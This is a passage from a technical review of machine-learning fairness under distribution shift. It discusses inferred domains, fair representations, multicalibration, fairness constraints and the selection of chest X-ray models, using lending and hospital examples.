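The experiments on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, were closer to ordinary practice. The smallest of the four training groups had 56 images and the largest 3,498. Creager and colleagues inferred two domains from a model that had seen the training data only once, then used Group DRO in the last step. Worst-group accuracy rose towards that of Group DRO with the real group labels. When they trained the first model for longer, EIIL performed worse, perhaps because a model relies most on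 backgrounds early in training. Inferring the domains added only 0.4% to the computing time.

EIIL also improved worst-group accuracy on the online comments described in the first section, but probably not by discovering demographic groups. The researchers used a shortcut that splits the cases into those the first model got right and those it got wrong. They tuned the first model using validation data with real group labels, and the version they chose predicted the same class for every comment. It therefore got all the comments in one class right and all those in the other wrong, so EIIL amounted to Group DRO with toxic and non-toxic comments as the groups. This could help if the ordinary model did poorly on toxic comments, but a developer could have done it without inferring any groups.

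This probably wasn't just bad luck. Creager and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their search, which compares cases with similar scores, can maximize its objective by putting all the positive outcomes in one domain and all the negative ones in the other. For a lender, the two domains would be defaulters and repayers. No score can then satisfy IRM's condition, because everyone in one domain defaults and nobody in the other does.

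Researchers still use the idea of inferring groups, as in the 2026 method of Wang and colleagues described in the last section.

### Why removing group information can't help on matching data

Fairness researchers have used adversaries like DANN's for years to build "fair representations", which keep as much useful information as possible but don't reveal a person's group. The original aim was demographic parity, but developers later used these representations to try to improve accuracy for disadvantaged groups. Jones and colleagues prove that fair representations can't do this when the training and test data have the same distribution.

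They divide the inputs, as before, into features X_Z that come from the disease and features X_A that reveal the group. I(A; R) is the mutual information between group and representation, which is zero if the representation reveals nothing about the group. A fair representation is "effective" if it removes something that an ordinary one would have contained:

I(A; R_ordinary) > I(A; R_fair) = 0 in the training data.

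It is "harmless" if it keeps everything in the inputs that helps to predict the outcome:

I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A) in the test data.

The proof starts from the fact that an ordinary model with unlimited data keeps only what helps it predict the outcome. If it keeps group information that a fair model would remove, X_A must help predict the outcome in the training data even when X_Z is known. A fair representation can depend only on X_Z, so if it is harmless, X_A must not help predict the outcome in the test data once X_Z is known. Both can be true only if the training and test distributions differ.

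In the earlier example, identical files have a default rate of 10% in group A and 20% in group B. If the groups are equally large and some other input reveals the group, a model that can't use this input predicts 15% for everyone instead of 10% and 20%. This makes predictions worse for both groups, raising the log loss from 0.325 to 0.336 in group A and from 0.500 to 0.509 in group B.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the harm. In this example it is small, and a lender with a cut-off of 40% would make the same decisions either way. The proof also assumes unlimited data. A model trained on a few hundred cases may pick up group information that only seems useful, and removing it could then help. A developer who wants demographic parity for its own sake may accept some loss of accuracy. But someone who claims that removing group information will improve predictions has to explain how the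 model's future data will differ from its training data.

### Eleven tests on medical images

Whether removal helps when the data do differ is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on subgroup separability, which is how accurately a model can predict the group from the inputs. Jones and Glocker report separability for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute as AUCs, where 0.5 would mean guessing.

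| Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the eye (PAPILA) | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k) | – | – | 0.891 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

A model's prediction is an average over the groups a patient might belong to:

P(Y | x) = Σ_a P(Y | x, a) P(a | x).

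The model can learn a separate rule for each group if the image reveals the group; otherwise, it applies the same mixture of rules to everyone.

This matters when the labels for one group are wrong. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a certain kind of image means a 60% chance of disease in both, but doctors have missed a quarter of the cases in group 1. The recorded rates are 60% for group 0 and 45% for group 1. A model that can't distinguish the groups predicts 52.5% for all patients with this kind of image and, with a cut-off of 50%, still diagnoses them in both groups. If the model can distinguish the groups perfectly, it predicts 45% for group 1 and leaves those patients undiagnosed because of the cases the doctors missed.

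Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this by marking 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and training ten models on each dataset. On correctly labelled test data, accuracy didn't fall significantly for any combination with a separability below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose. The other group mostly kept its accuracy, except when the groups were men and women in MIMIC, where its accuracy fell significantly. The researchers suggest that the models learned separate rules for men and women, which left less data for learning each rule.

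Jones and colleagues then tested whether removing group information would help. In 660 training runs, they compared ordinary training with two kinds of fair representation learning, one of which took account of the outcome. They treated the original datasets as unbiased and also made three biased versions of each by leaving out cases, corrupting images or corrupting labels in one group's data. These changes correspond respectively to the differences in prevalence, presentation and annotation described earlier. They always tested on unaltered data.

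When the training data were also unaltered, the main adversarial method did not clearly improve accuracy for either group in any of the eleven combinations, which fits the theorem. Accuracy fell most where separability was lowest, perhaps because the model could not remove the faint signs of group membership without also damaging signs of disease.

With biased training data, removal did help the disadvantaged group when the bias was in the images and separability was high, probably because the ordinary model had learned a special rule for the group's corrupted images that was wrong for its normal ones. Removal helped little with the other two kinds of bias, and substantially harmed both groups when separability was low. High separability was necessary for a gain in these experiments, but not sufficient.

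The result for prevalence makes sense because, if disease is rarer in one group's training data, signs of disease help predict the group, and an adversary that isn't given the outcome pushes the encoder to remove them. The result for wrong labels is harder to explain this way, because wrong labels leave the images unchanged.

Jones and colleagues introduced these biases artificially, and they acknowledge that real ones may be more complicated. Testing the method on a real bias requires an unbiased test set, and a developer who had enough unbiased data could train on it instead. A developer can still easily measure separability with the first of the five checks described earlier. If separability is low, these experiments are a good reason not to try removal.

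### How little a few groups reveal about a new domain

A lending model whose scores mean the same for men and women may not work in a new region. Suppose that people who work for a large local factory rarely default, whatever their sex. A score based on factory employment passes every comparison of men and women, but it will be wrong in a region whose factory has just closed. Comparing the two groups couldn't reveal this problem because both came from the same region.

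Li and Zhang state the missing condition formally. Their method, FAIRM, discards any representation whose relationship with the outcome, or whose own spread, differs between training domains, then picks the most accurate of those that remain. They prove that the result is calibrated in every domain, including unseen ones, under some conditions. One is that the training domains are diverse enough that every unstable representation shows such a difference between at least two of them. The score based on factory jobs violates this condition, and the lender can't check from its own records whether the condition holds.

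Two or three domains are very few, even if they are suitable. If a finished model fails in a share γ of all domains, the chance that it works well in all n domains drawn at random is (1 − γ)^n. A developer who sees the model work well in two such domains can therefore be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than 78% of all domains. If it works well in seven, the limit is 35%, and lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 domains.

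These figures are for a model that the developer chose before seeing the domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, analyse the harder case in which the developer trains on the same domains. Their method minimizes the worst error across the training domains, as Group DRO does. If some model has an error comfortably below a target in every domain, then with probability 1 − δ the share of new domains in which the trained model misses the target is at most a constant times

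(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

Here d measures how freely a model's success can vary across domains. It is the size of the largest set of domains for which, however the set is split in two, some available model does well on one part and badly on the other. If d is large, success in the known domains is weak evidence of success in the others. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, for a slightly larger family of domains, no method can do much better.

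The n in this formula counts domains, not people. Data on a million more loans to men and women would give the lender better estimates for each sex, but the number of domains would still be two. Two can be enough if all the domains are very similar, because d is then small. But a lender that already knew they were similar would have little need for domain generalization.

The theory also assumes that the developer's domains are a random sample from the same source as future ones. Groups defined by sex don't meet this assumption, because men and women aren't a random sample from a larger set of sexes. If only the groups' shares change, the lender doesn't need this theory, since worst-group risk already bounds the risk for every mixture of the groups.

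Some researchers do test on unseen groups. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, follow earlier work in treating the seven racial groups in a set of face photographs as separate domains. They also argue that splitting a single dataset often fails to produce meaningful shifts, and they built a new set of 100,000 faces from photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The four styles differ substantially in how attributes such as sex and race are associated with the labels a model has to predict. This makes the new dataset a harder test of whether fairness carries over, though four styles are a small sample.

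A lender that plans to expand should therefore use regions or years as its domains and compare the groups within each. Dividing 12 regions by sex gives 24 sets of loans, but still only 12 examples of how one region can differ from another.

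## Using fairness methods to gain robustness

Most of the methods so far began in robustness research, but multicalibration began as a fairness criterion and turned out to help with distribution shift. As introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), it requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes in each of a large family of groups, which may overlap. A lender's model might be well calibrated for women and for people with short credit histories, but still overestimate the risk of women with short credit histories.

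### Auditing and correcting a model

Let f(X) be the predicted probability of default, and let c(X) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The model is multicalibrated with tolerance α if

|E[c(X) × 1{f(X) = v} × (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α

for every group c in the family and every predicted value v, where 1{f(X) = v} is 1 for people with that prediction and 0 for others. In other words, among members of a group who all have the same prediction, the actual and predicted numbers of defaults may differ by at most a share α of all borrowers. A weaker version, multiaccuracy, ignores v and requires only that the errors roughly cancel out within each group.

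Since the average runs over all borrowers, the tolerance is loose for small groups. With α = 0.005, the predictions for a group with 5% of the loans can be off by 0.005 / 0.05 = 10 percentage points.

The algorithm finds a group whose predictions are off, corrects them and repeats. Suppose a crude model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 20% chance of default. The family contains three groups (everybody, people with short histories and people with low incomes), and α is 0.005, so the lender has to correct the predictions for any group whose predicted and actual defaults differ by more than five.

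| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, higher income | 500 | 80 | 16% | 16% |
| Long history, low income | 300 | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| Short history, higher income | 80 | 20 | 25% | 30% |
| Short history, low income | 120 | 40 | 33% | 30% |

1. Among the 200 people with short histories, the model predicts 40 defaults and 60 occurred. No other group has a larger discrepancy, so the lender raises their prediction by 20/200 = 10 points, to 30%.
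2. Of the 800 people still at 20%, 140 defaulted, against a predicted 160. The lender lowers their prediction to 17.5%.
3. This is too low for the 300 of them with low incomes, who had 60 defaults against a predicted 52.5. The lender raises their prediction back to 20%.
4. The 500 people left at 17.5% had 80 defaults against a predicted 87.5, so their prediction falls to 16%.

One discrepancy remains within the family. People with low incomes and a 30% prediction had 40 defaults, but the model predicts 36. The algorithm stops because this gap is within the tolerance, so the model still understates these people's risk by three percentage points.

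The algorithm always stops, because each correction lowers the model's mean squared error by more than α². The reduction is g²/s, where g is the discrepancy as a share of all borrowers and s is the share of borrowers whose predictions are corrected. The crude model starts with a mean squared error of 0.16, so it needs at most 0.16 / 0.005² = 6,400 corrections. *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) proves a limit of the same order, 1/α², for many other kinds of error, such as prediction intervals that contain the true outcome too rarely in some groups.

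Their limit covers only the number of corrections, not the work of finding each badly served group. That work can be very hard, since just thirty yes/no attributes define over a billion combinations. In practice, the developer fits a simple model, the "auditor", to predict the main model's errors from the inputs, then corrects any pattern the auditor finds.

Group DRO doesn't require the lender to know an applicant's group when it decides on the application, but correcting predictions by group does. A US lender could therefore correct predictions by length of credit history, but not by race.

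### Valid estimates in a population the model never saw

Take a covariate shift from a source population to a target, and let w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x) be the density ratio. Averaging over the target is the same as averaging over the source with weights w, so

E_target[Y − f(X)] = E_source[w(X) (Y − f(X))].

The right-hand side is the quantity that a multiaccuracy audit checks, with w in place of c. If the audit covered w, the average prediction in the target is wrong by at most α. If it covered only some similar function c, the error is at most

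α + E_source|w(X) − c(X)|,

because a predicted probability can't differ from a yes/no outcome by more than 1.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, used this connection to compare multicalibration with propensity weighting, the standard way to estimate an average in another population. Propensity weighting fits a model of how likely a case is to come from the source rather than the target, then uses it to reweight the source outcomes. Their theorem is

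error of the multicalibrated estimate ≤ error of the propensity estimate + α + Δ,

where Δ is the average difference between the fitted weights and the true ones. The developer has to fit new weights for every target, but needs to train the multicalibrated model only once, on source data. To get an estimate for a new target, the developer averages the model's predictions over people there.

Subpopulation shift is the easiest case. If applicants with short credit histories go from 5% to 30% of the total, w is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for them and 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 for everyone else. If both groups passed an audit with α = 0.001, the predicted default rate in the new market is off by at most (6 + 0.74) × 0.001, or about 0.7 percentage points. Auditing the groups therefore limits the error for every mixture of them, much as worst-group risk does.

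However, this result concerns averages. A model that gave everyone their group's default rate would pass the same audit, and the lender could forecast its total losses without knowing whom to refuse. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a rich enough family of functions, a multicalibrated model is also close to the most accurate one possible in every target. But to guarantee that a model with ten possible predictions is within 0.03 of the lowest possible mean squared error, the proof needs a squared calibration error below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and no lender has enough loans to check that.

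### Predicting deaths from one survey to another

Kim, Kern and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys linked to death records. The source survey had 20,050 adults and the target had 19,738. The source included many more old people and members of minorities, and 27.7% of its participants died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in the target. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the source, then corrected it with a linear auditor. The table gives each method's error in percentage points. The propensity method used a separate fit for each group.

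| | Died, target | Source average | Propensity weights | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 16.5% | 8.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | −0.4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| White | 18.7% | 18.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Black | 18.9% | 4.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
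| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The correction reduced the forest's error in 11 of 12 groups. The corrected forest also beat the propensity weights in seven of the 12, even though the weights used data from the target. But the model's estimate for people aged 18 to 24 was nearly twice their true death rate, and using the source average would have been slightly better.

A second experiment used harsher, partly artificial shifts. The task was to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 midterm elections, using 31,319 online interviews as the source data. The researchers estimated how the online sample differed from a set of high-quality surveys, then exaggerated the difference. The multicalibrated model's error stayed low with a linear auditor. With a decision tree as the auditor, the error was low when the shift also followed a decision tree but considerable when it followed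 a logistic formula. The auditor has to be able to represent the shift, and a lender entering a new market may not know what the shift looks like.

### When the same file means a different risk

None of this covers a change in P(Y | X), such as a recession in which people with identical files default more often. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to such changes by letting the groups depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. For each environment e in the training data, such as a region, they use the function

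h_e(x, y) = P_e(x, y) / P_source(x, y),

where the source is all the environments pooled. They require, for every predicted value v,

E_source[h_e(X, Y) (Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0.

Weighting the pooled data by h_e turns them into data from environment e. The condition therefore means that in each region, 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% go on to default. This is also the condition behind invariant risk minimization, with regions as the domains. Wu and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, including in approximate form. If the squared calibration error is at most α, no rescaling of the predictions could lower the mean squared error in any environment by more than 2√α, which is 0.02 when α = 0.0001.

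Because of the equivalence, this kind of multicalibration shares the main weakness of invariant learning, which is that it does not protect against changes unlike those in the training environments. It also limits which groups a developer can include. When groups depend only on the inputs, a model that predicts the true probabilities always passes the audit. But if the lender adds defaulters as a group, any prediction below 100% is wrong for that group because everyone in it defaults, and only a model that predicts every outcome perfectly can pass. Groups that pair an attribute with an outcome, which suit Group DRO, are therefore useless here. Wu and colleagues prove that the functions a given model can satisfy are combinations of density ratios for populations in which it is already invariant. Adding more functions can prevent the model from relying on useful inputs.

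Their algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, sorts the training cases by predicted value and, within each level, fits the outcomes using the functions h_e. It then retrains the model on these fitted values in place of the outcomes, and repeats until the fit stops improving. They compared it with ordinary training on three real datasets:

- For income prediction, with occupations as the environments, the typical error fell from 0.487 to 0.428. Group DRO reached 0.481 and invariant risk minimization 0.466. A model trained on data from the target reached 0.332, so the method closed 38% of the gap.
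- For the power consumption of ships, without known environments, the error fell from 1.92 to 1.61. CVaR training reached 1.69, a difference well within the variation between runs.
- For poverty estimates from satellite images, the correlation with true poverty in the worse of urban and rural areas went from 0.48 to 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.07.

Only the income result is clearly better than the alternatives, and all three tasks were to predict a quantity rather than a yes/no outcome such as default.

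### How much data, and which auditor

Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting* that when each round adds a correction of a kind the auditor can find, the model converges to the best one reachable by adding such corrections to the starting model. The final model is calibrated for every combination of the corrections, which can be a much larger family than the auditor searches in a single round. For example, sums of small decision trees can approximate very complicated groups. But if the auditor only adjusts the averages of a fixed list of groups, repetition adds no new groups.

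They also prove that calibration within groups can hold after a covariate shift, provided the audit covers each group multiplied by each plausible density ratio. A lender that expects younger applicants in a new region and wants predictions to stay calibrated for both sexes should audit young women and young men separately, instead of auditing age and sex one at a time. Any mismatch between the audited ratios and the true one adds to the error.

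A finer audit needs more data. In Ye and Li's bound, the number of cases needed grows as 1/α², so halving the tolerance α requires four times as many. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a proof that, for a finite family of groups, a number of order 1/ε³ is sufficient and necessary, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted multicalibration error. Halving ε then requires eight times as many cases.

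For a small group, these requirements soon become impossible to meet. If the lender divides its 500 short-history loans evenly among ten levels of predicted risk, each level has 50 loans. With a default rate of 20%, the observed rate at each level has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. An auditor that corrects a five-point discrepancy at one of these levels is probably fitting noise.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, found that noise also dominates attempts to measure multicalibration unless the measure allows for group size. Their metric is

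M = max_k D_k × σ_0 / σ_k.

D_k is the largest total error over any range of predictions in group k, as a share of the group. σ_k is the noise expected in that group if the model is perfectly calibrated, and σ_0 is the same for the whole population. With predictions of 20%, σ is 1.8 points for a group of 500 and 12.6 points for a group of 10, so a five-point error in the larger group is stronger evidence of a problem than a 12-point error in the smaller one. Judging errors against expected noise is statistically sound, but it lets a model serve a very small group badly without raising the metric. A lender that worries about such a group needs data from more loans to its members, because 10 cases are too few to show whether the model serves them well, whatever the metric.

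In Ye and Li's simulations, the results depended heavily on the auditor. The simulations used four demographic groups and two starting models, a linear model and a random forest. The forest was often more accurate overall but could be more biased within groups. Auditors that only shifted all predictions at a given level together achieved little unless the researchers also divided the data by group. Tree auditors, which can learn patterns from the data, reduced both bias and error much more. But when the researchers withheld the group variables from both the model and the auditor, and no other input indicated group membership, no auditor noticeably reduced the average group bias.

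Finer groups and more prediction levels also slightly increased overall error in some settings. The proof that every correction lowers the squared error does not rule this out, because it assumes that the developer knows the true averages. With limited data, later corrections increasingly fit noise. Stopping early helps, and choosing the number of rounds by cross-validation worked well in every setting tested.

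### Do well-trained models need it?

Multicalibration helps only if the model is miscalibrated for some group, and ordinary training may already have prevented this. Correcting a large miscalibration would noticeably reduce the loss, and a slightly larger model could include that correction. So if a slightly larger model can't achieve a much lower loss, the original model has no large miscalibration left. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument into a theoretical result for neural networks.

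Experiments partly support it. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tests in which some models had better multicalibration after isotonic regression than after a dedicated multicalibration step. Isotonic regression ignores groups and replaces each score with an observed outcome rate, never giving a higher score a lower rate. The dedicated step did worse on those tasks partly because it needs its own data, which the developer has to withhold from the original training. For a lender with 500 short-history loans, withholding half of them could easily hurt the model more than the corrections help it.

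A lender with a tuned tree ensemble should therefore first check whether held-out loans show a group discrepancy well beyond the noise. If they do, multicalibration is worth trying. Otherwise, ordinary calibration is probably enough. Neither method will make thin credit files more informative.

### When requiring equal risks improves accuracy

A developer can also impose a fairness constraint during training in the hope of doing better in the target population. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, by Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues, gives the exact threshold for two groups. Let r be the error rate of the best model with equal errors in both groups. The constraint lowers the average error in the target if the small group's share there exceeds

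(r − R_long) / (R_short − R_long).

For the lender with error rates of 5% and 30%, an equal rate of 20% gives the 60% threshold mentioned earlier. If the lender could equalize the rates at 10%, the threshold would fall to 20%. In a market where 30% of applicants have short histories, the average error would then drop from 12.5% to 10%. With the original mix of applicants, the constraint could lower the average error only by luck, because ordinary training is already designed to minimize average error on that mix.

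Maity and colleagues also show that if the most accurate model for the target has equal group risks, constrained training will find it, however unbalanced the training data are. A model with equal group risks has the same average error whatever the mix of groups, so the most accurate of these models on the training data is also the most accurate of them in the target. This requires enough data to estimate the small group's risk, and people within each group must be alike in the training and target populations.

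A similar result holds for constraints like equalized odds, which require equal risks among people with the same outcome. The result allows each group's share of defaulters and of repayers to change, but requires the overall default rate to stay the same. If that rate changes, the constraint can make the model worse, even when the best model for the target is perfectly fair. The shift between the cardiac units, where the equalized-odds adjustment backfired, was even less favourable, because patients with the same age and outcome differed between units.

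In a simulation that met these conditions, the constrained model's accuracy in a balanced target population hardly changed as the researchers varied the minority's share of the training data from 2% to 50%. At 20%, it was about 3 points more accurate than the ordinary model in the target and 1 point less accurate on data like the training data. Results on the COMPAS reoffending data were similar but smaller:

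| | Four sex and race groups equally large | Original mix |
|---|---|---|
| With equalized-odds constraint | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Without | 63.4% | 66.8% |

These experiments show that the constraint can help, but they don't compare it with reweighting the groups, which might achieve much of the same benefit, as Asiaee and Aryan argued. Unlike reweighting, the constraint doesn't require the lender to know what mix of applicants to expect.

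Its weakness is that it assumes the best model is equally accurate for everyone. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that this is false in credit, since even separate models for each group predicted minority applicants' defaults less well. If short credit histories contain less information, the lender may be able to equalize error rates only by making more mistakes about people with long histories. Such levelling down would make the model less accurate in most markets the lender might enter.

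### Constraints that equalize decisions

Demographic parity equalizes approval rates instead of risks, so the argument for equal-risk constraints doesn't apply to it. Suppose a lender knows exactly who will default, and the default rates are 10% for applicants with long histories and 20% for those with short ones. Without a constraint, the lender makes no mistakes, whatever the mix of applicants. Under parity, it has to refuse the same share of each group. When 95% of applicants have long histories, it makes the fewest mistakes by refusing 10% of each group. It then approves half of the defaulters with short histories, so its overall error rate is 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%.

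If short histories later make up 70% of applicants, the error rises to 7%. The best policy under parity would then be to refuse 20% of each group. This would wrongly refuse some applicants with long histories who would have repaid, but it would reduce the error to 0.3 × 10% = 3%. Training under the parity constraint therefore produced a policy that suited only the old mix of applicants.

As in the earlier medical example, parity could still improve accuracy if the recorded difference in default rates came only from biased data.

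## Choosing a model that stays fair at a new hospital

A hospital that wants software to read chest X-rays usually chooses among finished models, which the developers tested on other hospitals' patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how well such tests predict fairness at a new hospital. They trained 3,456 neural networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five other collections.

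That number is the product of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), or an X-ray with nothing wrong ("no finding"). The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. The methods were ordinary training, resampling by group, Group DRO, DANN, a variant of DANN that accounts for the diagnosis, and averaging the network's parameters over the course of training.

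The fairness gap was the difference in underdiagnosis rates between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. Underdiagnosis means calling a sick patient healthy. For the three diseases, the underdiagnosis rate was the false-negative rate. For "no finding", it was the false-positive rate, because a false positive there is a sick patient labeled healthy.

The six collections differ in several ways at once:

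| Collection | Place | X-rays | Patient over 80 | Effusion | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 20.0% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | – | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 22.6% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 7.5% | 0.7% |

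### Accuracy carried over better than fairness

On Boston patients, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts the age gap was about 20 points, and Group DRO and DANN could close it with little change in AUC. Yang and colleagues then pooled the other five collections and checked, for each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, whether the models that did best in Boston also did best on the pooled data.

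The correlation for accuracy was high in every combination, but the correlation for the fairness gap ranged from 0.98 (effusion, by age) to −0.50 (pneumothorax, by sex and race). It was negative in five of the 16 combinations, meaning that the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was below 0.5, so a small gap in Boston was at best a weak sign of a small gap elsewhere.

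These correlations compare models with one another and don't measure the size of the gaps. Even with a correlation of 0.98, every model's gap could have doubled. Pooling also makes the age results harder to interpret. Based on the table and the paper's age counts, NIH supplies about 39% of the pooled X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40 but only 1% of those of patients over 80. Part of an age gap could therefore be a gap between hospitals.

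### Splitting the new gap into its parts

To see where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into the old gap and the change in each group's error rate:

new gap = old gap + (change for group 1) − (change for group 2).

Their example is an ordinary model that they trained on CheXpert to recognise "no finding" and then tested on MIMIC-CXR. At Stanford, the false-positive rates of women and men differed by only 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women. It had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so nearly all of the new gap arose because the move harmed women more. (With the published old gap of −0.1, the terms add up to 3.0. They add up to 3.2 if the old gap was +0.1.)

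The formula is just subtraction, so it holds for any two groups and hospitals and doesn't explain why women's results got worse. It does show how closing a gap at one hospital can leave a larger gap at another. Suppose a model's miss rate is 5 percentage points higher for women than for men, and moving it to another hospital would raise the rate by 1 point for women and 6 for men. The gap at the new hospital would be zero. If the developer closes the original gap first and the move has the same effect, the miss rate at the new hospital will be 5 points higher for men. Something like this may have happened in the intensive-care example, where equalizing the odds in the general units widened the gap in the cardiac units.

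The choice of cut-off may also explain some of the increase in false positives for both sexes in the Stanford example. Yang and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each dataset, to maximize a score that balances missed cases against false positives. The best cut-off by this score usually produces more false positives when a label is more common, and "No finding" applied to 10% of the X-rays at Stanford and 40% in Boston.

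### Choosing without data from the new hospital

A developer may have to pick a model before seeing any patients from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice. They first kept only models whose AUC in Boston was no more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to pick one of these models from Boston data alone. They scored the rule by how much the chosen model's gap at the new site exceeded the smallest gap any of the models had there, and averaged the scores over 42 combinations of site, task and attribute.

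Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston led to larger gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model that encoded least about the patient's demographic group. To measure encoding, the researchers froze each model and trained a logistic regression to predict the patient's group from its internal representation. Models that encoded more also had larger gaps in Boston, with a correlation of 0.82 for age when predicting "no finding" and 0.59 for sex when predicting pneumothorax. In a separate comparison of training methods, the researchers selected the model with the smallest Boston gap from each method. Of these, the DANN model had the smallest average gap at other hospitals.

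The p-values make this evidence look stronger than it is. The p-value for the encoding rule against the smallest-gap rule is about 10⁻⁹³. A rank-sum test on two sets of 42 results can't produce a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, so the test must have compared the 1,000 resampled averages the researchers drew for each rule. Drawing more resamples would shrink the p-value further without adding any patients. If the test did use 1,000 draws for each rule, a p-value of this size means a random draw favoured the encoding rule about 76% of the time. For a version of the rule that measured encoding by AUC instead of accuracy, the figure is about 59%.

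The 42 settings also come from five X-ray collections, not 42 separate hospitals. CheXpert supplies 16 of them, including all eight that involve race, which the other four collections don't record. Some settings contain very few cases. VinDr has about 44 X-rays with pneumothorax, and if the condition were equally common at every age, about seven would be from patients aged 18 to 40 and two from patients over 80. With so few cases, a difference in miss rates between these two age groups would be mostly noise.

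The result still suggests that a model's fairness gap at its original hospital is a poor basis for choosing it, and low encoding is a reasonable tie-breaker between models of similar accuracy. But Yang and colleagues scored the selection rules only on fairness gaps, so the AUC requirement was the only protection against levelling down.

### When removing demographic information is a mistake

Demographic information is sometimes medically relevant. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should rely on a patient's sex as much as its real effect on the disease justifies. They consider race harder to judge because it may affect disease indirectly, for instance through poverty, and the connection can differ between places and change over time. They leave the decision to whoever deploys the model.

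Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, set out what complete removal costs. A representation with the same distribution in both groups enforces demographic parity, as explained earlier, so the groups' error rates e must satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

where π is how common the disease is in each group. If 5% of young patients and 25% of old ones have enlarged hearts, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 points, however good the images are.

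Matching the groups' representations only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this bound and leads to equalized odds, but it can still hide a real difference in severity. Suppose sick patients in one group tend to come to hospital late, with advanced disease. To match the distributions, the model has to represent their advanced disease the same way as the other group's milder disease.

Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on CheXpert after removing half of the women who had the disease, which made the disease much rarer in women. The calibration gap below is the difference between women and men in how far the average prediction is from the actual disease rate.

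| Disease and training | AUC for disease | AUC for predicting sex | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Fluid in the lungs, matched overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 5 points | 10 points |
| Fluid in the lungs, matched by diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 2 points | 7 points |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 9 points | 1 point |
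| Enlarged heart, matched overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 5 points | 7 points |
| Enlarged heart, matched by diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1 point | 5 points |

Disease detection hardly got worse, but the predicted risks became much less reliable. A calibration gap of 10 points could mean that predictions are right on average for men and 10 points too high for women. This matters if doctors use the predicted risk itself, for example to decide who needs a CT scan. Yang and colleagues' "no finding" models showed the same trade-off. Models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, with correlations from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age.

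None of the methods Parikh and colleagues tried removed demographic information completely. They suspect that earlier successes with removal came from methods that also removed only part of it, which discouraged shortcuts without destroying medical information. This would help explain why DANN could do well at new hospitals even though complete removal is harmful when disease rates differ. They recommend reducing demographic information to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate and fair, rather than trying to eliminate it.

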